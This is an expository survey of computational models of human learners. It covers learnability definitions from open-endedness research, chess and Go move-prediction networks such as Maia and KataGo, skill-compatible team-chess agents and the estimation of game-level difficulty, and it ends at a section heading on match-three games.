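# Computational models of human learners for scoring how learnable machine-made artifacts are

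## What it means to score an artifact for human learnability

AI systems now produce chess strategies, game levels, proofs, lessons and robot movements. People can learn from some of these and not from others, but testing each one on people is slow. Researchers therefore build learner models, programs that stand in for a human observer, and use them to score the output before any person sees it. The score estimates how much a person would learn from studying the output.

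Suppose a chess engine has found a thousand strategies that strong players do not use. A grandmaster cannot be taught them all, so someone has to choose the dozen worth showing. Playing strength doesn't help with the choice, because the engine wins with all of them. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers kept only concepts that a second AI agent could learn and that were absent from human games, then taught those to four grandmasters. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that filtering removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

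An artifact is anything a machine system produces that a person might learn from. The observer is the person or group who would do the learning, and learnability can only be judged for a specific observer. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs new but cannot grasp the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them new and can learn from them, while a superintelligent alien could analyze them all and find nothing new. Learnability is the degree to which exposure to artifacts improves a given observer's later predictions or performance. These are different measures, and the formal definition uses prediction.

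### Learnability as falling prediction error

Hughes and colleagues wanted to define open-ended systems, meaning systems that go on producing interesting new things. They picture a system that puts out artifacts one after another and an observer who tries to predict what is coming. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, number T. A loss, written ℓ(t, T), measures how bad that prediction was. Two conditions follow, where E stands for the average over whatever is random in the system:

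Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A system is novel if an observer who stops learning at any point will always meet a later artifact that is harder to predict. It is learnable if a longer history always makes a given artifact easier to predict. A system that is both novel and learnable is open-ended for that observer.

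Made-up losses for five artifacts show the difference. In this table both conditions hold, as far as five artifacts can show:

| Artifacts seen so far | Loss on no. 2 | Loss on no. 3 | Loss on no. 4 | Loss on no. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | – | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | – | – | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 4 |

Along each row the numbers rise, which is novelty. Down each column they fall, which is learnability: someone who has seen only the first artifact predicts the fifth with a loss of 10, and someone who has seen four predicts it with a loss of 4. The next table is just as novel, but experience buys the observer nothing:

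| Artifacts seen so far | Loss on no. 2 | Loss on no. 3 | Loss on no. 4 | Loss on no. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | – | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | – | – | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 10 |

Hughes and colleagues use a noisy television to show why a definition needs both novelty and learnability. A television showing uniform random static is learnable, because the viewer's model of the static approaches the true distribution. Once the model matches that distribution, only irreducible randomness remains, so novelty fails. If a remote control occasionally switches the television to some other arbitrary distribution, each switch may surprise the viewer, but the earlier channels carry no information about the next one. The losses then no longer decrease down the columns, as in the second table, so learnability fails.

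The strict condition is hard for real observers to meet, since a single increase in a column violates it. One reason is that people forget. Hughes and colleagues describe a reader working through increasingly complex Wikipedia articles who, on reaching the chain rule, no longer remembers what a derivative is, so the longer history has stopped helping. They also offer a weaker version, in which the probability that the loss fails to fall stays below some small number δ, which is closer to what one could measure in people.

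The observer must fix the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the artifacts, invent a private sequence that is both novel and learnable, and credit the system with it. Similarly, someone scoring strategies on a learner model would do well to write the test before looking at the strategies. The loss also determines what is worth learning. For example, a research student reading another lab's papers cares about predicting the method, not the font.

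Researchers still use this definition. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) uses it to analyze safety risks, and *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) applies it with an AI agent as the observer.

### From prediction to learning gain

The person choosing a dozen strategies from a thousand needs a number for each one, but the definition only gives a yes or no for a whole sequence. We can get such a number from the first table. Seeing artifact 2 lowered the loss on artifact 5 from 10 to 8, so artifact 2 was worth 2. This number depends on the order of the artifacts, though. An article on the chain rule is worth a good deal to a reader who has already read one on derivatives, and very little otherwise.

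The larger gap is between predicting a system and performing better oneself. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep generating novel and learnable policies without acquiring any information that improves its performance. They illustrate this with bandits, which are idealized slot machines with several levers whose payoffs are unknown. Suppose there are ten levers, each with a fixed payoff between 0 and 1 and no noise. A single pull reveals one payoff to endless decimal places, which formally counts as infinite information. Yet identifying the best lever never takes more than log 10, or about 2.3 nats (3.3 bits), so nearly all the information the player gains is useless for choosing a lever.

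Zhu and Van Roy propose counting only useful information, which they define as the least information about the environment that an action must carry to reach a given average reward. Their criticism concerns the agent that generates the artifacts, but it also applies to a human who watches. The proposed measure is less suited to the human case because it assumes a known reward function and they work it out only for bandits. In their examples, Hughes and colleagues themselves come closer to judging learnability by performance. They call the Go program AlphaGo learnable because people who study it improve their win rate against it, and they say that AlphaZero stops being learnable for an average player who "cannot figure out how to improve their own play".

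A usable score should therefore measure performance directly. Let S be an observer group's average score on a test. Show artifact a to one group and other material c to a comparable control group, and test both groups before and after. The learning gain of the artifact is

G(a) = [S_after(a) − S_before(a)] − [S_after(c) − S_before(c)].

The formula includes the second bracket because people improve for reasons unrelated to the artifact, such as getting used to the test or spending time on the subject. Schut and colleagues gave their comparison learner random chess positions for the same reason, since any course of study might help a little. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people on mathematics problems. People who received ChatGPT's worked help gained 17 percent, and people who received no help gained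 1.85 percent. By the formula, the help contributed about 15 points.

The test after exposure must use new items, so that memory of the answers isn't mistaken for learning, and people must take it without the machine. Both conditions matter as much as the control. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* describes a field experiment in high school mathematics in which unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised performance during practice but lowered it afterward, when the students worked alone. A version of the tutor with guardrails meant to promote learning largely avoided the harm.

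*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of comparison for a strategy found by a machine. Its 1,155 participants moved through networks of linked nodes, ten moves per network, gaining or losing points on each link. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points to reach a region where every move gained 400. This could earn 2,650 points, compared with at most 2,000 for always taking the best immediate reward. Participants formed chains of five generations, each learning from demonstrations by the one before. In half the chains, three of the eight players in the first generation were trained machines. The other chains were all human and served as the control.

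Every network was new to the person solving it, so copying a route did not help. People who could learn directly from the machines scored about 405 points more per network than their counterparts in the human-only chains. Three generations later, when the machines were no longer present, the advantage was still about 229 points. Because people were assigned at random to the two kinds of chain, differences in starting ability even out on average, and the comparison needs only the scores after exposure.

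A learner model replaces the people in the formula. It estimates G(a) for each of the thousand strategies, so researchers can focus human testing on the top few.

### Difficulty, predictability, legibility and the feeling of having understood

Several quantities are easier to measure than learning gain, and it is tempting to use one of them instead.

Difficulty is how often people at a given level fail an item now. In the human-only chains of Brinkmann and colleagues, only one participant out of 600 discovered the winning strategy, so by this measure the task was close to impossible. Yet in nine of the fifteen chains that began with machines, people learned the strategy in every generation, and in the other six they learned it for a while and then lost it. A filter that discarded hard strategies would have discarded this one. But in pilot experiments, strategies that required long and exact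 sequences of moves were too complex for participants to learn or pass on. Failure rate alone cannot distinguish hard strategies that people can learn from those they can't.

Predictability also differs from learnability. A spectator may notice that a chess engine always castles early and predict this correctly from then on, yet play no better than before. Sheth and colleagues point out that novelty makes future artifacts unpredictable by design, so an observer can learn fast from a system without being able to predict what it will produce next. Brinkmann and colleagues measured the two separately, recording both the points people earned and how often their moves matched the machines' moves.

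Legibility is how quickly an observer can infer an agent's goal from its behavior. A robot arm that swings wide toward the left of two cups reveals its goal at once, but the person watching learns nothing about how to reach for cups. Conversely, people learned the winning plan in the network task even though its first three moves look like mistakes and their purpose becomes clear only later.

Asking people whether they understood is perhaps the most tempting substitute for measuring what they learned, because it is easy. Hughes and colleagues list direct human feedback among the practical ways to assess learnability. In classroom research, however, students' sense of how much they learned has not always matched their test scores. In an experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues, undergraduates in active classes felt they had learned less than those in lectures, although they scored higher on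 the test. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 77 percent of students in classes with little group activity agreed that they had learned a great deal, against 67.5 percent in classes with a lot of it. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* contrasts the Deslauriers experiment with its own result, in which medical students felt they had learned more from active sessions than from lectures. The bias therefore does not always run the same way, which makes it hard to correct for.

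### Three questions for a learner model

Learner models differ in what they predict about a person. In the network task, a model can predict what a person does now. For example, nearly everyone who has to choose between a link that loses 50 points and one that gains 200 takes the 200. A model can also predict what a person infers. Someone who watches a demonstrator lose points three times in a row may conclude that the demonstrator has a plan, or that the demonstrator is careless. Or a model can predict what a person acquires, such as whether the watcher will accept early losses on a network that nobody has demonstrated. Only a prediction of acquisition estimates learning gain directly. The other two can still be useful, because people have nothing to learn from a strategy they already use and are unlikely to learn one whose purpose they misread.

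A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the network's outputs on a set of examples closer to the desired ones. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes answers by making these predictions repeatedly.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards for its actions instead of from examples of correct answers. The machine players of Brinkmann and colleagues are a small example. For each available link, a neural network estimated the total points the player would earn from then on if it took that link. After each move, training shifted the estimate toward the points just received plus the best estimate available from the next node, with later points counting slightly less. The program began with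 random moves and relied more on its estimates as they improved. It played 20,000 rounds in about five minutes and settled first on the shortsighted strategy that people use, then later on the better one.

Bayes's rule states how an observer should revise a belief in the light of evidence. The probability of a hypothesis h after seeing data d is

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d).

Suppose a watcher in the network task initially believes there is a 20 percent chance that the demonstrator has a plan and an 80 percent chance that the demonstrator is careless. The watcher then sees three losses in a row, which have a probability of 0.9 if there is a plan and 0.1 if the demonstrator is careless. The probability of a plan rises to 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 0.69. Models of human inference often assume that observers reason roughly this way.

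The Elo rating, finally, is a number for playing strength, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), from the international chess federation, gives the formula. If player A has rating a and player B has rating b, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A player rated 1700 who meets one rated 1500 has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76. Rating is an imprecise measure of learning gain. A player who improves by 50 points raises their expected score against a formerly equal opponent from 0.50 to 0.57, and it takes hundreds of games to detect that change reliably. Tests on chosen positions need far fewer observations.

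Ratings are also meaningful only within the pool of players that produced them. FIDE (2023) calls its scale arbitrary in its rating regulations, and actual results had stopped matching its official tables by the time it compressed its ratings in March 2024. A player rated 1500 on a chess website and one rated 1500 by FIDE can differ considerably in strength, so a model that imitates "a 1500 player" imitates players rated 1500 in one particular pool.

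## Predicting the moves of chess and Go players at a given skill level

The simplest learner model predicts what a person does now. Such models have advanced furthest in chess, largely because Lichess, a free chess website, publishes its users' games. Each record includes the moves, the time left on the clocks and both players' ratings, so a program can learn how players rated 1100 or 1900 move in the positions they face. Lichess computes its own ratings, which averaged 1525 in 2020.

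### Why a weakened engine does not play like a person

The obvious way to make a program play like a club player is to weaken a strong one. Stockfish, long the leading chess engine, searches a tree of possible continuations, and websites make it easier to beat by limiting how many moves ahead it looks. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether this makes its play more human. They collected positions from games between people in the same 100-point rating band and measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a program's top choice is the move the person played.

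Fifteen versions of Stockfish, limited to search depths from 1 to 15, matched between 33 and 41 percent of human players' moves. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones, and the version with the deepest search did best. The strongest version of Stockfish is therefore the best one for predicting a player rated 1100, even though it plays far better than that player. Another way to weaken an engine is to stop its training early, as can be done with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. The best version of Leela matched 46 percent of moves, but accuracy hardly changed with the players' rating. One version matched 40 percent of the moves of players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900 alike. A weakened engine can lose as often as a club player without playing the same moves.

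The same researchers built Maia, which uses AlphaZero's type of neural network but learns from human games instead of games against itself. It is trained to predict the move the person chose, good or bad. The researchers trained nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. The networks pick a move without looking ahead, because adding search lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Maia's accuracy ranged from 46 to 53 percent. Each network was most accurate for players close to its own band and steadily less accurate for players further away, a pattern that none of the weakened engines showed.

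### One network for every rating

Nine separate networks make it awkward to compare skill levels. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Maia-2* that the networks may predict that players at one level find the right move, players at the next level blunder, and players one level higher find it again. Maia-2 replaces the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as input, an approach called skill conditioning.

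The network receives a position as a stack of 8-by-8 grids, with one cell for each square of the board. Twelve grids mark where each type of white and black piece stands. The others record whose turn it is, which castling moves remain possible and whether a player can capture en passant. Several layers turn the stack into feature maps, which are also 8-by-8 grids. Each number in a feature map measures how strongly a learned pattern is present on a square. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of how Maia-2 simulates players across skill levels, reports 18 input grids and eight feature maps.

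The network also looks up a vector, a learned list of numbers, for each player's rating. It has 11 vectors: one for ratings below 1100, one for each 100-point band from 1100 to 2000, and one for everything above.

Position and rating come together in an operation called attention. Each feature map produces three vectors, known as a query, a key and a value. The network compares a map's query with the keys of all the maps, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. Maia-2 adds the rating vectors to the queries before making the comparison:

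Q* = Q + [e_a, e_o] W*

output = softmax(Q* Kᵀ / √d) V

Here e_a and e_o are the rating vectors of the player to move and the opponent, joined end to end. The learned matrix W* converts the joined vector to the query length d, and softmax turns scores into weights.

Suppose one feature map marks undefended pieces and another marks weaknesses around the king, though learned maps seldom have such clear meanings. At a low rating, their scores might be 2 and 1, which softmax turns into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the vector for a higher rating shifts the scores to 1 and 2, the weights swap, and the king map now has more influence on the prediction for the same position. After several rounds of this weighting, the network assigns a probability to every legal move.

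Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on 169 million games. It correctly predicted 53.25 percent of moves on the test positions from the original Maia work, against 51.39 percent for the best single Maia network. Its predictions are also more consistent across skill levels, which matters more for comparing those levels. Tang and colleagues call a position monotonic if the predicted probability of the correct move rises with every step up in skill. About 1 percent of positions were monotonic under the original Maia networks, and 27 percent were under Maia-2. The test is strict, since one small dip between neighboring skill bands disqualifies a position, and nothing in Maia-2 forces the probabilities to rise. Some of the dips in the other 73 percent may be real, because players at a middling level can know enough to make new kinds of mistakes, but others are presumably noise.

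### Squares as tokens, blended ratings and past boards

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, May 2026) introduced Maia-3, the most accurate general predictor so far. Maia-2 applies attention to feature maps that each cover the whole board, whereas Maia-3 applies it to the 64 squares. Each square is a token, the unit that an attention network processes, so the network can learn directly how one square affects another. To help with this, Maia-3 adds a learned number, which depends on the whole position, to the attention score of each pair of squares. For a square with a rook on it, for example, the added numbers can favor squares that a rook could reach. The network also represents each move as a pair of squares, the start and the destination, and outputs a score for each pair.

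Ratings enter as a blend of two learned vectors, one for an imaginary player rated 0 and one for an engine-like player rated 5000. For a player rated k,

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k) / 5000.

A player rated 1500 gets 70 percent of the weak vector and 30 percent of the strong one. The blend changes slightly with every rating point, whereas Maia-2's bands make no distinction between players rated 1501 and 1599 but separate players rated 1499 and 1501. Tang and colleagues chose bands because the way people play does not change in proportion to their rating. The blend still allows for this because the later layers of the network can respond to it unevenly.

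Each token in Maia-3 describes the current board and the previous seven. Each square is represented by 352 numbers, made up of twelve indicators for each of the eight boards and two rating vectors of 128 numbers each. By the rules of chess, the current position contains nearly everything that matters for choosing a move, and Maia-2 uses no earlier boards. Earlier moves have a fairly large effect on human choices, though Tang and colleagues had considered it small. In a small version of Maia-3, adding seven past boards raised accuracy from 54.0 to 55.4 percent, while going back 31 boards brought no further gain. The benefit was greatest for weak players. Someone who has spent five moves preparing an attack will probably continue it, whether or not the position still justifies it.

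Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, assembled the test set that researchers now use to compare these models. It contains 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games played in 2022, where each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. They left out each side's first five moves, because many players memorize openings, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, which can be close to random. Their model, Allie, processes a game as a language model processes text, with moves in place of words. It predicts the next move and how long a person would think before making it, and it can use the predicted time to decide how far to search. The table gives the results, with a margin of error of 0.1 points.

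| Model | Moves matched | Parameters (adjustable weights) | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million | no |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 million | yes |
| Allie without search | 55.7% | 355 million | no |
| Maia-3, smallest of three sizes | 55.4% | 5 million | no |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion | no |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million | no |
| Original Maia, nearest band | 51.6% | 92 million in nine networks | no |

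GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI that wasn't designed for chess, predicts players' moves more accurately than Maia-2, probably in part because it receives the whole game so far. *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) reports 55.23 percent accuracy for a model with 15 million parameters. Its test positions come from slower "rapid" games, so the table leaves this figure out. Giving the model the last 20 moves as well as the position raised accuracy by 5.24 points, and adding the time control and clock raised it by another 2.38.

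### Why no model can reach 100 percent

In six years the best accuracy on human moves has risen by between five and six points, which looks meager until one asks how high it could go. People of the same rating make different moves in the same position, and one person may choose differently on different days. A model that has to name one move can do no better than to name the most common one. If x stands for everything the model has as input and m for a move, the highest possible accuracy is

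average over x of max_m P(m | x).

Suppose that players rated 1500 split 45, 30 and 25 percent among three moves in some position. A model given only the position and the rating can match at most 45 percent of them. Now suppose that earlier moves sort these players into two equal groups, one that splits 70, 20 and 10 percent among the three moves and another that splits 20, 40 and 40. A model that also has the earlier moves can match 70 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second, or 55 percent overall. Past positions, clock times and personal records help in this way, by raising the highest accuracy a model can reach even though the players' choices stay the same.

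Monroe and colleagues think that Maia-3 is already close to the maximum possible accuracy for weak and intermediate players, where its accuracy levels off near 50 percent. Their evidence is indirect. Larger networks improve predictions for strong players several times more than for weak ones, as one would expect if the remaining unpredicted variation in weak players' moves is mostly random. The maximum is difficult to measure directly because positions seldom repeat after the opening.

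Accuracy also ignores how much probability a model gives to moves other than its first choice. Perplexity accounts for this. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the moves people played, so a perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely moves. On one set of positions, Tang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 4.67 for the best original Maia network and 4.07 for Maia-2, which means the typical probability of the move played rose from about 0.21 to 0.25. For scoring artifacts, this improvement is more useful than a gain in accuracy, because a score depends on the probability of a particular move, which is often not the most likely one.

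Prediction has different limits for the very strongest players, because they calculate moves ahead. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) takes Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, has Stockfish evaluate them, and trains a small extra network to adjust the probabilities. For blitz players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1 to 66.1 percent. Between 2500 and 2800, predictions improved by less than 1 percent, but the model mostly had no engine evaluations for those positions, so this is weak evidence about whether search would help there. The comparison is cleaner in Go, where Carlson used search for both amateurs and professionals. Search improved predictions by about 2 percent for professionals and by practically nothing for amateurs. That agrees with the 2020 finding that search made Maia worse at predicting club players.

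The data on elite players is also unreliable. Carlson found that at least three quarters of the raw decisions by accounts rated above 3000 came from computer accounts or from accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. A model trained on these decisions would partly imitate engines, making it a poor guide to what a grandmaster does not yet know.

### Go players and individual players

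In Go, the counterpart of Maia is the human-imitation network of KataGo, an open-source Go program. This single network predicts moves at all ranks from the position, both players' ranks and the date of the game. The date matters because styles of play change, and professionals now study with engines. The network could predict a move almost never for a professional in 2015 but often for one today, so whether a strategy counts as new depends on the year as well as the player.

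These networks can also be used to estimate a player's rank from the moves. Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues (2025), in *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games*, set KataGo's network to ten ranks and computed, at each rank, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the player's moves. They combined these means with the output of an existing strength estimator and a measure of how many points the player lost through mistakes. The combined method picked the correct one of 11 rank groups 80 percent of the time with ten games per player and 92 percent with 20, compared with 71 and 84 percent for the existing estimator alone. The method improved estimates of chess ratings by a similar amount when it used Maia's networks instead of KataGo's.

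Leaving out the imitation network reduced the ten-game result in Go from 80 to 73 percent, while leaving out the severity of mistakes made no difference. Oddly, the network's settings for weak players were good at telling the strongest players apart. A setting of 7 dan gives similar probabilities to the moves of 8-dan and 9-dan players, but a setting of 1 dan gives distinctly lower probabilities to the 9-dan player's moves. Someone scoring artifacts has to set a learner model to some skill level, and this method can find the right level for a new observer from a handful of games.

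Players with the same rating can still play very differently. Earlier attempts to adapt Maia to one person needed about 5,000 of that person's games, but 99 percent of Lichess users have played fewer than that. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced the number to about 20 with a system called Maia4All. They first picked prototype players, who had long records and were spread evenly over all rating bands, and retrained Maia-2 with a separate vector for each of them in place of the rating vector. They then trained a second network to recognize which prototype had made a given series of moves. For a new player, this second network finds the prototypes with the most similar play and averages their vectors. Training on the new player's own games then adjusts this averaged vector while the rest of the network stays fixed.

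With 20 games, accuracy on the new players rose from 51.4 to 53.2 percent. Adapting Maia-2 directly, without prototypes, raised it by about half a percentage point. The "new" players had long records that the researchers cut short for the test, so the result may not carry over to beginners, whose play changes from week to week. Beginners may still benefit most from a personal model. Carlson fitted personal vectors to players rated from 1000 to 2500 and found that the weakest benefited most. Predictions improved by 1.4 percent for players below 1250 and by 0.3 percent for those above 2250.

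### Scoring a strategy with a move predictor

Suppose an engine recommends a strong move in each of three positions, and someone asks a model such as Maia-3 how likely players of different ratings are to find it. The probabilities here are invented:

| Strong move | Rated 1100 | Rated 1500 | Rated 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recapture a bishop | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Quiet rook move | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
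| Long-term pawn sacrifice | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

An observer rated 1500 learns nothing from the recapture, because players at that level already make it. The rook move is a good candidate because most players at 1500 miss it and about half of those at 1900 find it. Looking only at the model's top choice would hide most of this, since the rook move probably isn't the top choice at 1500, and a probability of 0.22 would look the same as 0.01.

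A strategy usually applies in many positions, so a score for it can average over them. One simple version for an observer rated 1500 is

D(a) = average over the positions of strategy a of [P(strong move | 1900) − P(strong move | 1500)].

If the strategy behind the rook move also applies in two other positions, where the differences are 0.35 and −0.04, then D is (0.29 + 0.35 − 0.04) / 3, or 0.20. Averaging helps because a single position, such as the one with the negative difference, can mislead. Even Maia-2's predictions rise smoothly with skill in only about a quarter of positions. With a few dozen positions per strategy, a researcher could rank a thousand strategies overnight and set aside those that players already use.

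The pawn sacrifice is the difficult case, and it is typical of machine discoveries. The concepts that Schut and colleagues selected are absent from human games, so a model of human games will give such moves a low probability at every rating, and D will be close to zero for all of them. This confirms that the strategies are new, but D, like a failure rate, cannot identify the ones that people could learn, such as the winning strategy in the network task of Brinkmann and colleagues.

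### Players at different ratings are different people

Even for the rook move, D compares players rated 1500 with different players rated 1900 at the same time, so it does not measure learning. Tang and colleagues write that Maia-2 "directly captures how people improve", but the network learned from moves labeled with ratings and never received one player's games in order as that player got better.

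The numbers for the rook move have two possible explanations. Players may pick up the idea as they climb from 1100 to 1900, in which case a good lesson would let them have it sooner. Or some people may have had a feel for such moves since childhood and reached 1900 partly because of it, while those who stayed at 1100 would get little from the lesson. Both processes produce the same games with the same ratings, so a model trained on those games gives the same probabilities either way. People who quit chess distort the picture further, because they disappear from the higher bands and leave behind those who kept improving.

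Following the same people over time would help, and Lichess has the records to do it. But researchers have mostly treated change over time as a nuisance. For Maia4All, Tang and colleagues restricted each prototype player's record to a single year, partly because strength and style drift. Even a record of one person's rise from 1500 to 1900 would cover years of games, books and coaching. It could show that the person had come to play the rook move, but not how much an hour spent on this strategy had contributed. To estimate that, a model needs data on what people studied and how they played afterward, preferably with a control group. Maia-2 and Maia-3 have no input for a lesson. They predict move probabilities from a position and two ratings, and Maia-3 also uses some past boards.

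KataGo's dates give slightly better evidence of learning because they let researchers compare players of the same rank from before and after engines became common. This comparison shows what a community has adopted, but not which material taught the players or which of them learned.

### Moves that a weaker player can use

A person can also adopt a strategy and then fail to carry out its next step. Suppose an engine's move gives a player an 80 percent chance of winning if they find the right follow-up and a 30 percent chance if they don't. If players rated 1100 find the follow-up one time in five, the move gives them 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3, or a 40 percent chance. A simpler move that gives them a 55 percent chance would be better. The engine's move is better only for players who find the follow-up more than half the time.

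Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024). They regard a strong program's moves as understandable, in a limited practical sense, if a weaker player can take over and follow them up effectively. The weaker player was Maia 1100, the original network for that band, which represents roughly the 20th percentile of Lichess players. They paired it with a strong partner in two team formats. In the tag-team format, a coin flip before each move decides which partner makes it, and the partners may not consult each other. In the hand-and-brain format, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chooses the move. The opposing team was always Leela and another copy of Maia 1100.

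The researchers designed three strong partners. The tree agent searches ahead using only Maia's own predictions and evaluations, so it explores the continuations Maia would be likely to play. In the tag-team format, the expector simulates the moves each player would make under every possible outcome of the next two coin flips, then picks the move with the highest average chance of winning according to a strong engine. The attuned agent is a copy of Leela trained further on games between mixed teams.

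All three beat Leela as partners in both formats. The expector did best in the tag-team games, with 66.5 percent of the points, and the tree agent did best at hand-and-brain, with about 60 percent. In ordinary chess against Leela, the tree agent scored 0.5 percent and the tag-team expector 14 percent, so greater playing strength cannot explain their success. Resembling the weaker partner is not enough either, since Maia took 40 percent when it played alone against the Leela team in the hand-and-brain format. In the tag-team games, the expector gave up 0.21 percentage points more winning chance per move than Leela did, but its Maia partner gave up 0.84 points less than the Maia on Leela's side.

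Part of that difference comes from misleading the opponent rather than helping the partner. Hamade and colleagues found that all three agents also set traps, choosing moves after which the opposing Maia was likely to make a mistake. They found that the attuned agent set traps, but they found no short-term help to its own partner. A good team score is therefore weaker evidence of understandable play than it first appears, since an obscure move that confuses the weak opponent also raises the score.

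The results also depend heavily on the particular partner. When models of 23 real Lichess players replaced Maia, an expector that relied on the nearest standard Maia network still won, but its median score dropped to 53.3 percent. When the researchers replaced Maia with a weakened Stockfish of equal strength, agents built for Maia lost, so they needed a partner with a similar style as well as equal skill. The accuracy of the learner model therefore matters, because a strategy chosen to suit Maia 1100 may suit actual people rated 1100 less well.

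*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) studies how to choose between the moves of a humanlike player and an engine. The team consisted of Maia 1900 and a version of Leela of about the same strength, and a manager chose the move whenever the two disagreed. Against a weak Stockfish, Maia alone scored 40 percent and Leela alone 35 percent. With a stronger Stockfish as manager, the team scored 48 percent. Making this manager much stronger raised the score only to about 50 percent, although the strongest manager would have scored 94 percent playing by itself. A manager trained on the results of the team's own games, without receiving the proposed moves, reached 54 percent. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the Stockfish manager judges each move as if it were going to play the rest of the game itself, when Maia and Leela have to play it. When Leela was somewhat stronger than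 Maia, the Stockfish manager did better than the trained one, and with larger gaps neither manager improved on Leela alone.

An engine's evaluation of a move is thus a poor guide to its value for a weaker player, and a model like Maia can correct it. But a player can make use of a move without learning it. Maia's weights stayed fixed throughout the team games, so its learning gain would be zero even after a thousand games beside the expector. A person in Maia's place might learn a great deal from such a partner, or might come to rely on being handed easy positions. Experiments with human players could distinguish these outcomes, but Hamade and colleagues left them to future work.

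## Estimating how hard a generated game level is for people

Maia can imitate club players because Lichess keeps records of their games, but nobody has yet played a newly generated level, so researchers have to estimate its difficulty some other way. Procedural content generation uses algorithms to make game content such as levels, terrain and puzzles. It is faster than designing by hand, but *Runtime Evaluation of Procedural Content Generation in an Endless Runner Game* (2026) notes that generated content can be unsolvable, poorly balanced or technically invalid.

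A solver, a program that looks for any way to complete a level, catches many impossible levels. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a test in which solver agents completed 88.4 percent of 250 generated levels. But a level that a solver completes may still be trivial, or unfair because a person can only get through it by luck. To reject those levels before anyone plays them, a generator needs a player model that estimates how often people would fail.

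### Agents with human limits

The simplest player model is a weakened search program. Monte Carlo tree search picks a move by simulating many continuations, partly at random, and favoring those that score well. Running fewer or shorter simulations makes it play worse. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) argues that people judge unfamiliar games by this kind of quick, shallow simulation.

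*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compared predictions of how new games would turn out with the result of near-optimal play. People's predictions differed from that result by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.25 for a shallow planner called the Intuitive Gamer and 0.06 for full tree search. People's average was closer to the shallow planner's, but that doesn't prove that the two misjudge the same games, and limiting Stockfish's depth did not make it choose club players' moves. Still, a difficulty estimate only has to match how often people fail, which is easier than matching their moves.

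In action games, the handicap applies to the agent's reactions. Suppose a jump succeeds if the player presses a button within 50 milliseconds of the ideal moment. An agent with perfect timing always makes the jump, but one whose presses vary around that moment with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds makes it 68 percent of the time, and makes three in a row only 32 percent of the time. An agent trained with these timing errors also learns to prefer a safe path to a fast, risky one.

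### Predicting failure and quitting in match-three games

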